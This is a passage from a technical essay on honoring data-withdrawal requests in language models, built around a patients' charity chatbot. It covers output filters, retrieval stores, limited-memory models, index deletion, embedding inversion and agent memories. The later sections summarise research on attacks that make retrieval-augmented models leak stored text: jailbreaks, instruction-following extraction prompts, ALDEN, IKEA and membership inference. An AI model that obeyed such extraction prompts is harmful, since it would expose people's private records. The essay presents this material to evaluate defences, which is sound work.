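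On MUSE's news articles, the method came close to that ideal. A corrected Llama 2 13B scored 20.5 on continuing the forgotten articles, against 21.0 for a retrained model, and 36.4 on questions about them, against 38.1. Its score on retained articles was only about two points lower than the retrained model's. NPO with training on retained data lost about twelve points there and had a privacy leakage of 65%, compared with 10% for the corrected model. (Suriyakumar and colleagues tried four values of α and reported the best.)

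This method comes closer to retraining than most of those tested on MUSE, but it requires the developer to train a new model on exactly the data that people have withdrawn and consult it for every answer. For the charity, that would mean training a small model on only her twelve posts, and it's hard to see how this honors her withdrawal. Running two 7-billion-weight helpers beside a 13-billion-weight model also about doubles the computation for each answer.

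Turani and colleagues' own method leaves the weights alone and steers the model's activations away from the forgotten material whenever a question resembles it. When forgetting two TOFU authors, it easily passed the test of being indistinguishable from a retrained model. For ten authors, their smallest Llama model failed the test, with a forget quality of 0.0014. The method withstands the rounding that undoes many changes to weights, because the developer can compute the steering directions from the compressed model. But the developer has to recompute them for each new request from everything withdrawn so far, and therefore has to keep all of that data.

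### Keeping secrets in a retrieval store

One form of output suppression is easy to confuse with retrieval-time exclusion because it also edits a retrieval store. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *When Machine Unlearning Meets Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, add an entry to the store for each item the model should appear to forget. For a training record, the entry contains the record itself followed by an instruction to keep it secret. When somebody asks about the record, the software retrieves the entry, and the instruction makes the model decline to answer.

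The entry needs both the record and the order. In tests, the order alone succeeded about 22% of the time because the software rarely found it. The record alone succeeded about 5% of the time, and the two together succeeded 99% of the time. The method worked on GPT-4o and Gemini, whose weights outsiders cannot change. Hiding five topics took about a minute, compared with 79 minutes for gradient ascent.

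Retrieval-time exclusion removes her passages from the store, whereas the secrecy method adds them and depends on the software fetching them every time. If the charity has deleted her passages, a user who tricks the chatbot can't get them from the store. Under the secrecy method, the model's prompt contains her post word for word, so the same trick could reveal it. If the model had barely memorised the post, the secrecy method could make disclosure more likely than doing nothing.

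The method's success rate depends on what the user knows. It stayed above 87% against common jailbreaks, which are prompts written to override a model's rules. For training records, it fell to about 21% when users knew how the method worked and had the full text of the secrecy order. Wang and colleagues consider a leak of that text unlikely, and they acknowledge that the model still has the knowledge. When Turani and colleagues retested the method on the TOFU benchmark, it scored between 0.00 and 0.09 on their scale of forgetting.

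### When a filter is worth having

None of these methods blocks output from a copy of the model that runs without them. OpenAI's name blocks applied to ChatGPT but not to its developer API, which offers the same models. Anyone who downloads a model's weights gets any data the model has memorised, without the filter. The charity's partner organisation would also have to install the filter, and the charity would have to trust the partner to leave it on.

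Still, a company that hosts its own model can have a filter running within minutes of a request, while retraining may take months. A filter that acts only on matching questions leaves the model's other abilities intact, and the company can remove it as easily as it added it. A filter can also give a plain refusal where an unlearned model might invent a diagnosis. Changing the weights isn't reliably safer, since a reworded question or a little further training can undo much approximate unlearning. Most people who use a patients' chatbot are not attacking it, and for them a filter that recognises the right questions may prevent nearly every disclosure.

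Thaker and colleagues suggest using filters as a temporary measure until the developer can change the model. Graßhoff and colleagues see little role for them beyond emergencies in which every other measure is disproportionate, and regulators may not accept them as erasure. The charity needs a filter only until its retrained chatbot is ready. It should then delete the filter's list, since that may be its last remaining copy of her words.

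## Keeping sensitive material in a retrieval store outside the weights

The charity has to retrain its chatbot only because it fine-tuned a model on the posts. If it had kept them only in the retrieval store, deleting hers would have kept them out of later answers, provided no copies remained elsewhere. This approach works only if the sensitive text was in fact never used in training, so the developer has to give up whatever the model could have learned from it.

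### Two ways of using stored text

Like most such systems, the charity's software puts retrieved passages in the prompt, where the model processes them like any other user input. This works with any model, including commercial ones that outsiders can only query. But the store influences the answer only through the model's processing of the prompt, so a weak model can still answer wrongly when the prompt contains the right passage.

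The alternative is to change the model's next-token probabilities directly. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, introduced a method for this called kNN-LM, where kNN stands for *k* nearest neighbours:

1. The software runs the model over the whole collection once. For every token, it stores the model's internal representation of the text leading up to that token (a list of numbers), together with the token itself.
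2. While the model is writing, the software takes the representation of the text so far and finds the *k* stored representations nearest to it. The original experiments used 1,024.
3. Each neighbour votes for the token stored with it. A neighbour at distance *d* gets a vote of size exp(−*d*), so near neighbours count for much more than distant ones.
4. The software mixes the result of the vote with the model's own probabilities.

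For a possible next token *y*, the formulas are:

*P*(store) = (sum of exp(−*d*) over the neighbours that vote for *y*) / (sum of exp(−*d*) over all *k* neighbours)

*P*(final) = λ × *P*(store) + (1 − λ) × *P*(model)

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the store gets in each prediction. Khandelwal's group got the best results with λ at 0.25 when the store held the same kind of text as the training data, and at 0.65 when it held a different kind.

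Suppose the chatbot has written "The drug that finally helped me was", and the software finds three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3. The nearest, from one of the twelve posts, gives "lithium" a vote of 0.368. The other two, from other members' posts, give votes of 0.135 and 0.050 to other drugs. "Lithium" therefore gets 0.368/0.553, or about 0.67, of the total. If the model alone gives "lithium" a probability of 0.02 and λ is 0.5, the final probability is 0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 0.02, or about 0.34. Once the charity deletes the post, "lithium" gets no votes (assuming the next-nearest neighbour doesn't add one), and its final probability falls to 0.01.

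kNN-LM needs far more room than the text itself, because it stores a long list of numbers for every token. In Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, 2.2 gigabytes of text became a 44-gigabyte store. It also has to search that store for each token it writes, whereas a system that uses the prompt can search once per question.

### When the weights already know the text

Now suppose the charity had also fine-tuned the model on her post, and the model had memorised it well enough to give "lithium" a probability of 0.6 on its own. The final probability is then about 0.63 before deletion and 0.30 after it. Even 0.30 overstates the deletion's effect. It is lower than 0.6 only because half the weight now goes to neighbours that name other drugs, and a copy of the model running without the store would still give 0.6.

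Retrieval-time exclusion works only for data that stayed out of the model's training, including any training done by another developer. Another developer is unlikely to have trained on posts from a members-only forum, but this is hard to rule out for newspaper articles. A company that puts articles in a retrieval store may be using a model whose developer trained on them years earlier.

Developers also have a reason to use the same text for both training and retrieval, because doing so improves a model's predictions. When Khandelwal and colleagues gave a model a store built only from its own training data, its perplexity on Wikipedia articles fell from 18.65 to 16.12. Perplexity measures how unsure a model is of the next token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 16 means the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens.

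More recent work suggests the same. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) studies retrieval from the same data a model was trained on. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 30 million to 3 billion weights and gave each one a store of either unseen text or its own training text. For the larger models, retrieving from training text provided 72% to 92% of the benefit of retrieving from unseen text.

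A store's usefulness is not evidence that the weights don't also contain its material. To check, the developer needs a record of the training data, or has to switch off the store and run the kind of extraction test that the charity would run on its fine-tuned model.

### SILO

Developers had mostly used the same data for training and for the retrieval store. In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) separated the two to reduce legal risk. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on text they considered low-risk. The main version used public-domain material, such as court decisions and out-of-copyright books, and text under permissive software licences, mostly code. News, recent books, e-mails and clinical notes went only into the store.

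They then tried both ways of using stored text on eight kinds of writing that the training data covered badly or not at all. (Their paper prints the kNN-LM vote without the exponential. Taken literally, that would give the most distant neighbours the most say, so it must be a slip.) For comparison they used Pythia, a model of similar size that its developers had trained on a broad collection containing a lot of copyrighted text. These are some of the perplexities:

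| Text | SILO, no store | SILO, passages in the prompt | SILO, kNN-LM | Pythia, no store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes | 19.0 | 15.6 | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| Enron e-mails | 13.2 | 9.9 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| News | 23.3 | 16.8 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Amazon reviews | 34.9 | 33.7 | 26.0 | 23.0 |
| Recent books | 19.3 | 18.6 | 17.4 | 12.6 |
| Average of all eight | 19.0 | 16.9 | 12.0 | 11.3 |

With kNN-LM, the store closed about 91% of the average gap to Pythia. Putting retrieved passages in the prompt closed only 27%, probably because a model trained on court rulings and code handles e-mail poorly even when the prompt contains another e-mail. Min and colleagues found that most of the remaining gap came from the model's own predictions, and that the nearest-neighbour search worked well on unfamiliar kinds of text.

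The result is less general than it looks from the average. Each kind of test text had its own store of matching text, so the software searched only Enron e-mails when tested on e-mails and only clinical notes when tested on clinical notes. A general-purpose chatbot has to search every kind of material together, though the charity's chatbot doesn't, since its forum is about one illness. Pythia also had no store in this comparison, and it beat SILO when given one.

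The clinical notes came with personal details masked out. Min and colleagues dropped any note that was more than half masking and left the masked details out of the score. The 6.6 figure therefore shows that a store helps a model predict the way doctors write. It doesn't prove that patient data works best in a store, because it doesn't measure performance on names, dates or addresses, the details a patient would most want to withdraw.

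"Low-risk" also meant low risk of a copyright claim. Court decisions and other legal texts made up more than a quarter of the main model's training data, and court decisions often name people and describe their injuries or divorces. Min and colleagues did not filter out personal information, and they warn that parts of their collection may still pose privacy risks. Information about someone named in one of those rulings would be in SILO's weights, which is the same problem that personal information in any other model's training data creates.

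They tested deletion with the seven Harry Potter books, measuring how well the system predicted each book with the other six in the store and again with none of them. The average perplexity was 12.9 with the other books and 16.5 without, against 17.4 for the model with no store at all. Removing the books took away most of the store's benefit, and the rest presumably came from other fiction. This tests influence rather than extraction, because the book being predicted was never in the store. Extraction hardly needed a test, because the system can't copy a text that is in neither the store nor the weights.

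### What a model loses by training on less

Without its store, SILO was much worse than Pythia on most kinds of text, which made training only on clean data seem to weaken a model considerably. The gap has since narrowed. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) gathers 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, and two models with 7 billion weights trained on it perform about as well, without a store, as Meta's first two Llama models did at the same size and on a similar training budget. Those Llama models date from 2023, so they are an old standard. An open licence also doesn't mean that the people described in a text have consented to its use.

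*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) came closer to measuring what a model loses when consent is withdrawn. It compared models with 1.5 billion weights trained with and without websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to crawl them. As of January 2025, respecting those requests led to almost no loss of general knowledge. Leaving out major publishers, however, hurt performance in specialised fields such as biomedical research.

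That pattern makes sense because general knowledge appears on so many websites that losing some of them hardly matters, while specialist knowledge may appear on only a few. This is a problem for a patients' chatbot, whose most valuable material is what members know about living with a rare illness and have written down nowhere else. The chatbot has to get that material from a retrieval store instead.

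On factual questions, a model can benefit from text in a retrieval store without being trained on it. Khandelwal and colleagues trained a model on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia and gave it a store of 3 billion tokens. It predicted new articles better than a model trained on all 3 billion (a perplexity of 13.73 against 15.17). In *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, Shao, He and colleagues (2024) added passages to the prompt from a store of up to 1.4 trillion tokens. With fewer than 100 billion of those tokens, Llama 2 7B beat Llama 2 13B without a store on two sets of factual questions. Building the store also took much less computation than training on the same text, since a small model only has to process each passage once to compute its embedding.

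### Facts and skills

One objection is that a retrieval store can supply a date or a name but can't teach a model to reason. A chatbot that looks up what members wrote about a drug might still fail to work out that two of their experiences conflict.

The evidence for kNN-LM supports this. Geng and colleagues added it to three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, using one store made mostly of Wikipedia text, news and reviews and another made of mathematics textbooks. Each store lowered perplexity on text similar to its contents. The models got slightly better at simple tasks, such as telling a good review from a bad one, but generally got slightly worse at reasoning. Llama 2 7B solved 14.8% of a set of school mathematics problems without a store, 13.5% with the textbook store and 12.1% with the general store.

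One of their examples, a question asking for an actor who had starred in *Stargate SG-1* and guest-starred in *Twin Peaks*, shows why. The neighbours pointed to actors from *Stargate SG-1* because similar passages continued that way, and the method had no way to check a name against the other show. Even when Geng and colleagues ensured that the correct answer was always among the neighbours, Llama 3 8B's score on these two-step questions rose only from 25 to 50 out of 100.

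This weakens the case for SILO more than its perplexities indicate. Min and colleagues also ran ten classification tests, on which kNN-LM raised the average from 57.0% to 71.1%, about level with Pythia's 70.8%. But most of those tests were of sentiment and topic, the kind of task where Geng and colleagues found that kNN-LM helps. SILO may still have been well behind Pythia at reasoning, and the published tests would not have shown it.

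Passages in the prompt should do better, because the model can combine information from two of them. Early results were modest. Shao and colleagues found steady gains on a broad exam of academic subjects, but never enough for a smaller model to overtake a larger one. Their results on medical exam questions were mixed. They suspected that their store had too little relevant material.

Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, give good reason to think that retrieval can help with reasoning. They built a store of 380 billion words by discarding most of the web pages and adding textbooks, mathematics and academic papers, then re-ranked the search results with a more accurate method. With this store, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 39.8% to 53.1% on a hard exam covering 14 subjects, and from 46.9% to 55.9% on competition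 mathematics. With a store of only mathematics pages, it scored 52.7% on the competition problems. They had removed passages that closely matched the test questions, so the model was probably not just copying answers. It seems to have found something like a worked method and applied it.

*Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) keeps a store of reasoning procedures outside the model's weights. The results were mixed for a model that had probably already trained on a similar collection, though the store still helped on competition mathematics and programming.

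None of these experiments shows that a store can replace training. Llama had read an enormous amount of mathematics before anybody handed it a textbook. Singh and colleagues come closest to testing this, because they controlled everything their models read. They estimate that a store is a poor substitute for further training until a model has trained on about five tokens per weight, which would be 15 billion tokens for their largest model. After that, each stored token did the work of several training tokens. The gains also levelled off early: the models typically got 91% of the largest improvement from a store with only one token per weight. (Shao and colleagues saw no levelling off, but with bigger models and a far bigger store.)

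The objection matters less for honoring withdrawals, because a model can learn to reason without the data that people might withdraw. It doesn't need anyone's medical history to learn to compare two accounts or do arithmetic. The developer can train on public text and keep the forum in the store. The skills at risk are those that only the sensitive text can teach, such as recognising which of a newcomer's worries experienced patients would take seriously.

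### Moving only the facts out

Limited-memory language models divide the data differently. They train on the sensitive text but try to keep the facts in it from reaching the weights. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, built the first ones from Wikipedia. A helper model goes through the training text and marks the facts, each as a subject, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birth date, 15 August 1769. The marked facts go into a database, which in this case held 54.6 million of them. During training, the software leaves the values out of the error:

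*L* = −(sum of log *p*(token) over all tokens except the marked values)

Training therefore teaches the model to write a database lookup after "Napoleon was born on" and never pushes it to make "15 August 1769" more probable there. When the finished model reaches such a point, it writes the lookup, the software inserts the closest match from the database, and the model continues writing. From the post "I got my diagnosis in Leeds on 9 March", the model would learn how people write about a diagnosis, and "Leeds" and "9 March" would go to the database.

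A model of this kind with 382 million weights wrote biographies in which 31.9% of the factual claims were correct, compared with 14.0% for an ordinary model trained on the same text and 34.0% for Llama 2 7B, which is about 18 times its size. Zhao and colleagues also ran the TOFU test on a larger model by deleting the database entries for ten of the 200 invented authors. The model passed without losing usefulness or needing further training. NPO, the best weight-changing method they compared, made the model somewhat less useful.

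Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, dropped the rigid subject-relation-value format. Their model stores short stretches of text and searches for them with its own internal state, so it doesn't have to write out a query. Trained on Wikipedia and general web text, a model with 360 million weights scored about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on hard factual questions. They then barred it from using the store, to find out what the weights had kept:

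| Test | Ordinary model, same training text | Co-LMLM with its store | Co-LMLM without its store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard factual questions | 1.3 | 21.7 | 0.5 |
| Trivia questions | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| Completing a stated fact | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| Questions about obscure subjects | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |
| Accuracy of biographies | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |

The drop between the last two columns mainly shows that the store is useful, though Feldman and colleagues conclude from it that the knowledge has moved there. For deletion, the relevant comparison is between the weights alone and an ordinary model. The weights score clearly lower on trivia and on completing facts. On obscure subjects, the closest these tests come to private individuals, they score about the same, and their biographies are more accurate than the ordinary model's. Some of these scores must come from guessing (a surname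 often indicates a nationality), so they don't show how many facts ended up in the weights. Models this small also memorise few obscure facts anyway, which leaves little for the method to prevent.

In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) tested deletion one fact at a time. They deleted a fact from the 382-million-weight model's database, along with any entries that gave the same fact under other names, then asked the model about it with lookups working and again with them disabled. Over 12,228 such tests, the model produced the deleted answer with lookups disabled only 0.11% of the time.

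That figure is impressively low, but it may understate what the weights hold. Zhao and colleagues had found that a model of the same design and size, with its database off, could still complete 38.5% of a set of factual statements, against 52.0% for an ordinary model. Their test was easier, since it accepted the right word anywhere in the first five. But Raeesi and Roed also used settings that make the model more likely to attempt a lookup, and a disabled lookup returns "unknown", which does little to prompt recall from the weights. Feldman and colleagues blocked the lookups themselves and made the model continue without them, which seems a better test.

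With lookups working, the model recovered deleted facts more often. It still gave the right answer 0.7% of the time on the original Wikipedia database, and 13.6% of the time on small databases that Raeesi and Roed had filled with differently worded routes to the same answers. For example, after they deleted the entry giving Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States, the model found the answer in an entry for the seat of government. The model had answered only about a third of the questions on those small databases correctly before any deletion, so it kept roughly two-fifths of its original accuracy. Whether it could recover a fact depended almost entirely on which neighbouring entries remained, and little on how the question was phrased.

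When consent is withdrawn, limited-memory models have a more basic weakness than any these numbers show. Unlike SILO, which never trains on the sensitive text, a limited-memory model trains on all of it except the marked values, so whatever the helper model fails to mark goes into the weights. Picking out birth dates on Wikipedia is manageable, but a patient's account of how her marriage changed after the diagnosis has no obvious value to mark. Zhao and colleagues say that extending the method beyond simple facts about named things remains difficult. If the charity had built its chatbot this way, it could delete "Leeds" and "9 March" in seconds but would still have to work out how the rest of her twelve posts had affected the weights.

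Some new systems called memories hold knowledge in a trained network instead of a store. *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026) trains a separate network to hold long-term knowledge, which a developer can attach to different models. The developer can detach the whole network, much as with a FlexOlmo expert, but can't delete one person's entry because the knowledge isn't divided into entries.

### Asking for two kinds of consent

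The charity's simplest option would have been to keep the forum posts in a store and add retrieved passages to the prompt of an ordinary model trained on other people's public text. The model would have had the facts in the posts and, based on evidence from Lyu and colleagues, probably some of the members' ways of thinking through a problem, but it might have lost some of their manner. The charity wanted answers like those of an experienced member, and fine-tuning is an effective way to teach that. Nobody seems to have measured how much of a community's voice a model can pick up from a few retrieved posts.

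Min and colleagues suggest letting data owners set different permissions for training and for the store, because people may agree more readily to a use they can reverse. The charity could ask for both permissions on its consent form. It would fine-tune only on posts by members who had agreed to training after reading, in plain words, that withdrawing later would mean waiting for a new model. Everyone else's posts would go only in the store. The member with the twelve posts might well have agreed only to the store, and the charity would then not have had to retrain any weights when she withdrew, unless another member who agreed to training had quoted her.

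## What deletion from a retrieval store must reach, and what leaks from it

Suppose the member had agreed only to the store. When she withdraws, the charity has no weights to retrain, but it has more to delete than twelve entries, because a running chatbot makes copies of what it fetches. One of her posts reads "I got my diagnosis in Leeds on 9 March". The software split the discussion into slightly overlapping passages, so her sentence may be in two of them, and put their embeddings in an index for fast searching. When newcomers asked questions, it cached common answers for reuse, logged the conversations, and had a model summarise the longer ones. It also backed everything up every night.

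| Copy of the post | What deletes it | What commonly survives |
|---|---|---|
| Passages of text | Deleting every passage that contains any of it | Quotations in other members' replies; text in the unused space of the database file |
| Embeddings in the index | Rebuilding the index and destroying the old file | Entries that the software only marked as deleted |
| Cached answers | Emptying the cache | Answers with no record of the passages behind them, if staff delete selectively |
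| Chat histories and logs | Searching by passage number and by wording | Paraphrases |
| Summaries and agents' memories | Deleting or rewriting whatever a model wrote with the post in its prompt | Details that later summaries took from earlier ones |
| Backups | Expiry, or destroying an encryption key | A full set of the other copies until then |

Emptying the cache is easy and slows the system only a little, but someone has to remember to do it. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026), a paper on repairing agents' memories, warns that summaries and cached outputs may stay visible after their source is gone.

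Even the plain text can remain in the database file after it is deleted. SQLite, a widely used database, normally marks a deleted row's space as free and leaves the text there until new data overwrites it. When Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (*Forget the Lineage*, 2026) deleted 35 test messages from an SQLite database, all 35 were still in the file.

### Why an index keeps deleted entries

Comparing a question with every embedding in a large store would be slow, so most stores use a graph, usually an HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world) graph, which links each embedding to some of its nearest neighbours. A search follows these links, getting closer to the question at each step. Removing an entry breaks the routes that ran through it, which may make another member's passage unreachable.

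*How Should We Evaluate Data Deletion in Graph-Based ANN Indexes?* (Yamashita, Amagata and Matsui, 2025) compared three ways of deleting an entry. The fastest was marking the entry so that the software leaves it out of the results. Cutting the entry and its links out of the graph took longer, and rebuilding the graph from the remaining entries was slower still when deletions came in small batches. Searches worked best after rebuilding and worst after marking, which made them less accurate as updates accumulated.

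*Graph-based Nearest Neighbors with Dynamic Updates via Random Walks* (2025) found the opposite, with marking giving the most accurate results of the methods it compared. The difference probably comes from how the software treats marked entries. Yamashita and colleagues' version removes them from a finished list, which leaves gaps, while the other version passes through them and keeps searching. That makes the search slower. By the end of the test, marking needed about three times as many comparisons as the paper's own method, and its memory use never shrank.

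So engineers have good reasons to mark entries as deleted first and remove them later. FreshDiskANN, a system that *ANNLib* (2026) builds on, marks entries and leaves their removal to a separate consolidation step. The timing of that step matters for an erasure request, and on a quiet forum the step might not run for months.

In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) loaded 5,000 Wikipedia articles into ChromaDB, a popular store, and deleted 500 with the normal command. The database correctly reported that it had no such records, but the researchers recovered all 500 embeddings, practically unchanged, from the index file. FAISS, a search library, has no delete function for the HNSW index they tested. Weaviate's files grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after deletion. The researchers could not read Weaviate's file format, so the growth only suggests that the embeddings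 remained.

The charity's index is probably small enough to rebuild after every withdrawal. A rebuild does nothing about older copies of the file, however.

### Turning embeddings back into text

A leftover embedding would matter little if nobody could read it, and developers have often assumed that nobody can. In 2023 Morris and colleagues showed otherwise with a method called vec2text. One model guesses a text from the embedding. The software computes the guess's own embedding, and a second model uses the difference between the two embeddings to revise the guess, over and over. In its best setting the method recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly, according to Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*

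Elaasar and Lopes trained the same attack against newer commercial embedding models. Training it for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small took about two and a half days on five graphics cards. They assumed an attacker with a stolen embedding and ordinary access to the service that produced it. Ignoring capitalization, they recovered 47.4% of health-related texts and 24.5% of general instructions exactly from OpenAI's embeddings, and 31.6% and 18.5% from Mistral's. All the texts were only 60 to 80 characters long. The health-related ones were requests to a chatbot, many of them formulaic, and a patient's own account would be less predictable.

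Longer passages are harder to reconstruct. Chakraborttii and colleagues ran vec2text on deleted embeddings of Wikipedia text up to 512 characters long, and the reconstructions scored 0.207 for overlap with the originals, where 1 is a perfect match. That is low, especially since embeddings with heavy random noise added still scored about 0.07, because any two pieces of fluent English share some words. But the attack recovered details even where it got the wording wrong. It recovered 25.5% of the names and 46.4% of the places from 98 biographies of living people. From 1,000 invented patient records, it recovered 49.9% of the surnames and 28.0% of the diagnoses, but no dates of birth. On real intensive-care notes, it recovered almost nothing until the researchers trained it on medical text.

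A store that deletes the text but keeps the embeddings therefore still holds an imprecise copy of the post. Somebody who got hold of the index file might not recover the sentence "I got my diagnosis in Leeds on 9 March", but could well recover Leeds and the illness. Compressing the embeddings doesn't help much, since storing each number in a single byte left 93% of the overlap score.

The attacks are also getting easier. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes Zero2Text, which needs no training or leaked examples, only the ability to query the embedding model. Every attack the paper compares requires either that access or some leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. Many stores use an embedding model that anyone can download or rent, so this requirement is a weak barrier.

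### Summaries and agents' memories

An agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks, often over many sessions. Many agents keep a memory that the model writes. Suppose the charity's chatbot does this. When a newcomer asks about getting diagnosed, the software fetches the Leeds post, and the model notes in the newcomer's file that one member waited until 9 March for a diagnosis in Leeds. The next month, the model uses that note to write a longer profile, which doesn't identify the post as a source.

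Ameur and colleagues measured how often deleted messages survive in the memory a model writes from them. They inserted 71 messages containing invented secrets, such as door codes, into ten long conversations and had Qwen2.5 7B, a fairly small model, write summaries and facts from the conversations. In 60 cases, the model copied the exact secret into at least one summary or fact. The researchers then deleted the 71 messages and gave an attacker every file and current key. With ordinary deletion, the attacker recovered the secret, or at least its subject, in 70 cases. When the system instead encrypted each message with its own key and destroyed that key, the attacker still succeeded in 67 cases, because the summaries and facts remained readable.

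Existing products leave much of this to the people who use them. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) reports that deleting saved memories, chats, files and data from connected apps in ChatGPT takes separate operations. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) points out that mem0, an open-source memory component, leaves consistent deletion to the application built on it. Ameur and colleagues read the code of mem0 version 2.2.1 and found that its delete operation writes the deleted memory's text into a history table.

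### Destroying a key instead of finding every copy

Nobody wants to edit backups, but encryption can make that unnecessary. The charity gives each member a key, encrypts her passages and embeddings with it before they reach the disk, and destroys the key when she withdraws. This makes every copy unreadable, including those in last year's backups. In tests by Chakraborttii and colleagues, destroying the key reduced the recovery of personal details to zero, and encrypting 500 embeddings took 2.5 milliseconds.

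However, their design appears to encrypt the embeddings only at the moment of deletion, so a backup from the week before would still hold them in readable form, and the researchers found that a backup is as easy to attack as the live file. The embeddings have to be encrypted before they are backed up, and the key has to be unrecoverable once deleted. A key that the charity deletes from an SQLite database may survive in the file's free space, just as a message can, which is why Chakraborttii and colleagues recommend keeping keys in separate hardware.

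A key for each person does not cover what a model wrote from her posts. Ameur and colleagues solve this by making the key to each memory depend on the keys to everything that was in the prompt when the model wrote it:

*k*(memory) = hash(*k*(source 1), *k*(source 2), …, the memory's own secret)

Nobody can compute a hash without all of its inputs. If the charity destroys the key to the Leeds post, nobody can recompute the key to the newcomer's note or to the profile the model wrote from it, so the charity doesn't have to find either one. In the experiment with 71 secrets, an attacker with every file and every current key recovered none of the secrets.

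The price is that the charity also loses memories that had nothing to do with her. A note becomes unreadable if her post was merely in the prompt, whether or not the model used it. If a model writes each memory from *f* messages and users delete a random share *p* of all messages, a memory survives with probability:

(1 − *p*)^*f*

With 1% of messages deleted, a memory written from 100 messages has a 37% chance of surviving, and one written from four has a 96% chance. The experimental results were close to this formula's predictions. Deleting 1% of messages removed 73.0% of the memories when the model summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, but only 3.8% when it worked from four messages at a time.

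With whole-session summaries, the system's score for answering questions fell from 27.8 to 13.8 out of 100. It recovered to 27.9 after the model rewrote the lost summaries from the remaining messages. An agent built to forget should therefore write short notes, each based on a small amount of text. The method can't help if the person withdrawing consent said the same thing in another post she hasn't withdrawn, or if somebody copied the readable text earlier.

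### What outsiders can get from a live store

Before she withdraws, her post is probably easier to extract from the store than it would be from the weights. A single copy in a large training set usually leaves little trace in the weights. Fine-tuning is riskier, but the risk varies between models. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) tested models with 1 to 2 billion weights and found that the same number of repetitions could produce almost no extraction from one model and a lot from another. Extraction from a store doesn't depend on repetition, because the software puts the post into the prompt word for word and an attacker only has to get the model to repeat it.

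In an early study, *The Good and The Bad*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that retrieved from a store of 200,000 conversations between patients and doctors, and sent it 250 questions about particular diseases. GPT-3.5 Turbo copied at least 20 tokens directly from the store in response to 183 of the questions. They also found that adding a store made models less likely to recite their own training data, so the leak partly moves from the training data to the store.

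Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, got all 25 customised versions of ChatGPT they tested to leak material from their stores, with at most two questions each. With 100 questions, they extracted 41% of a 77,000-word book (about 32,000 words) and a smaller share but more text from a 1.57-million-word collection (3%, or about 47,000 words). A patient whose record is one among thousands has some protection against an attacker who extracts text indiscriminately, but much less against one who asks about her illness.

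A model that follows instructions well also follows an attacker's instructions, and more capable models were no safer in these tests. Under the same attack, the highest score for overlap with the retrieved text was 80 out of 100 among models with about 7 billion weights and 99 among those with about 70 billion.

Later attacks are more systematic. The attack in Lyu, He and colleagues' *ALDEN* (2026) estimates which topics a store covers and directs its questions towards material it has not yet retrieved. With 250 questions it extracted 574 different passages from a medical store, compared with 445 for the best earlier attack. In *Connect the Dots*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked only questions that an ordinary user might ask. Within 1,000 questions, the software had fetched an average of 66.8% of the store across four collections. That figure counts the passages retrieved to produce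 the answers, and many of the answers would have paraphrased them. Paraphrase may be tolerable for a novelist, but it still reveals the same facts about a patient.

An outsider who already has a copy of a post can use membership inference to check whether it is in the store. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains that systems tend to answer more accurately and consistently when the store contains the relevant document, so questions about details found nowhere else can reveal whether the post is there. *DCMI* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reported that its attack had a 10% to 20% advantage over an earlier one on two real platforms, Dify and MaxKB.

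Some evidence suggests that retrieval stores leak less than fine-tuned models. In *Ensemble Privacy Defense for Knowledge-Intensive LLMs against Membership Inference Attacks* (2025), five of seven membership tests scored lower on average against retrieval than against fine-tuning. One simple test scored 0.69 against fine-tuned models and 0.53 against retrieval, where 0.5 is guessing. But researchers designed these tests to detect training data from the probabilities a model assigns. The tests don't query the system about its contents, as an attacker probing a store would.

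### Defending a live store

Access rules are the most dependable defence because they act before the search. Each passage is labelled with who may see it, and the software searches only the passages that the person asking may see. No question can make the prompt leak a post that never entered it. Access rules also let the charity block her passages within seconds of her request, while the slower deletion continues. They don't stop a member who is entitled to read the forum from copying it.

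Other defences try to recognise an attack. Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, tested four of them against six attacks. One is a similarity threshold, which stops the software from fetching passages that only loosely match the question. Against an attack that used artificial strings of words, the threshold cut the share of fetched passages that were new to the attacker from 60.9% to 24.0%. Against IKEA, an attack made of natural questions, the share rose from 24.5% to 31.3%, presumably because the filter removed repeats. Stricter thresholds stopped nearly every attack but also blocked much of what honest users needed. Having a language model screen questions for bad intent blocked most of the attacks but not IKEA, whose questions are the kind a nosy neighbour would ask.

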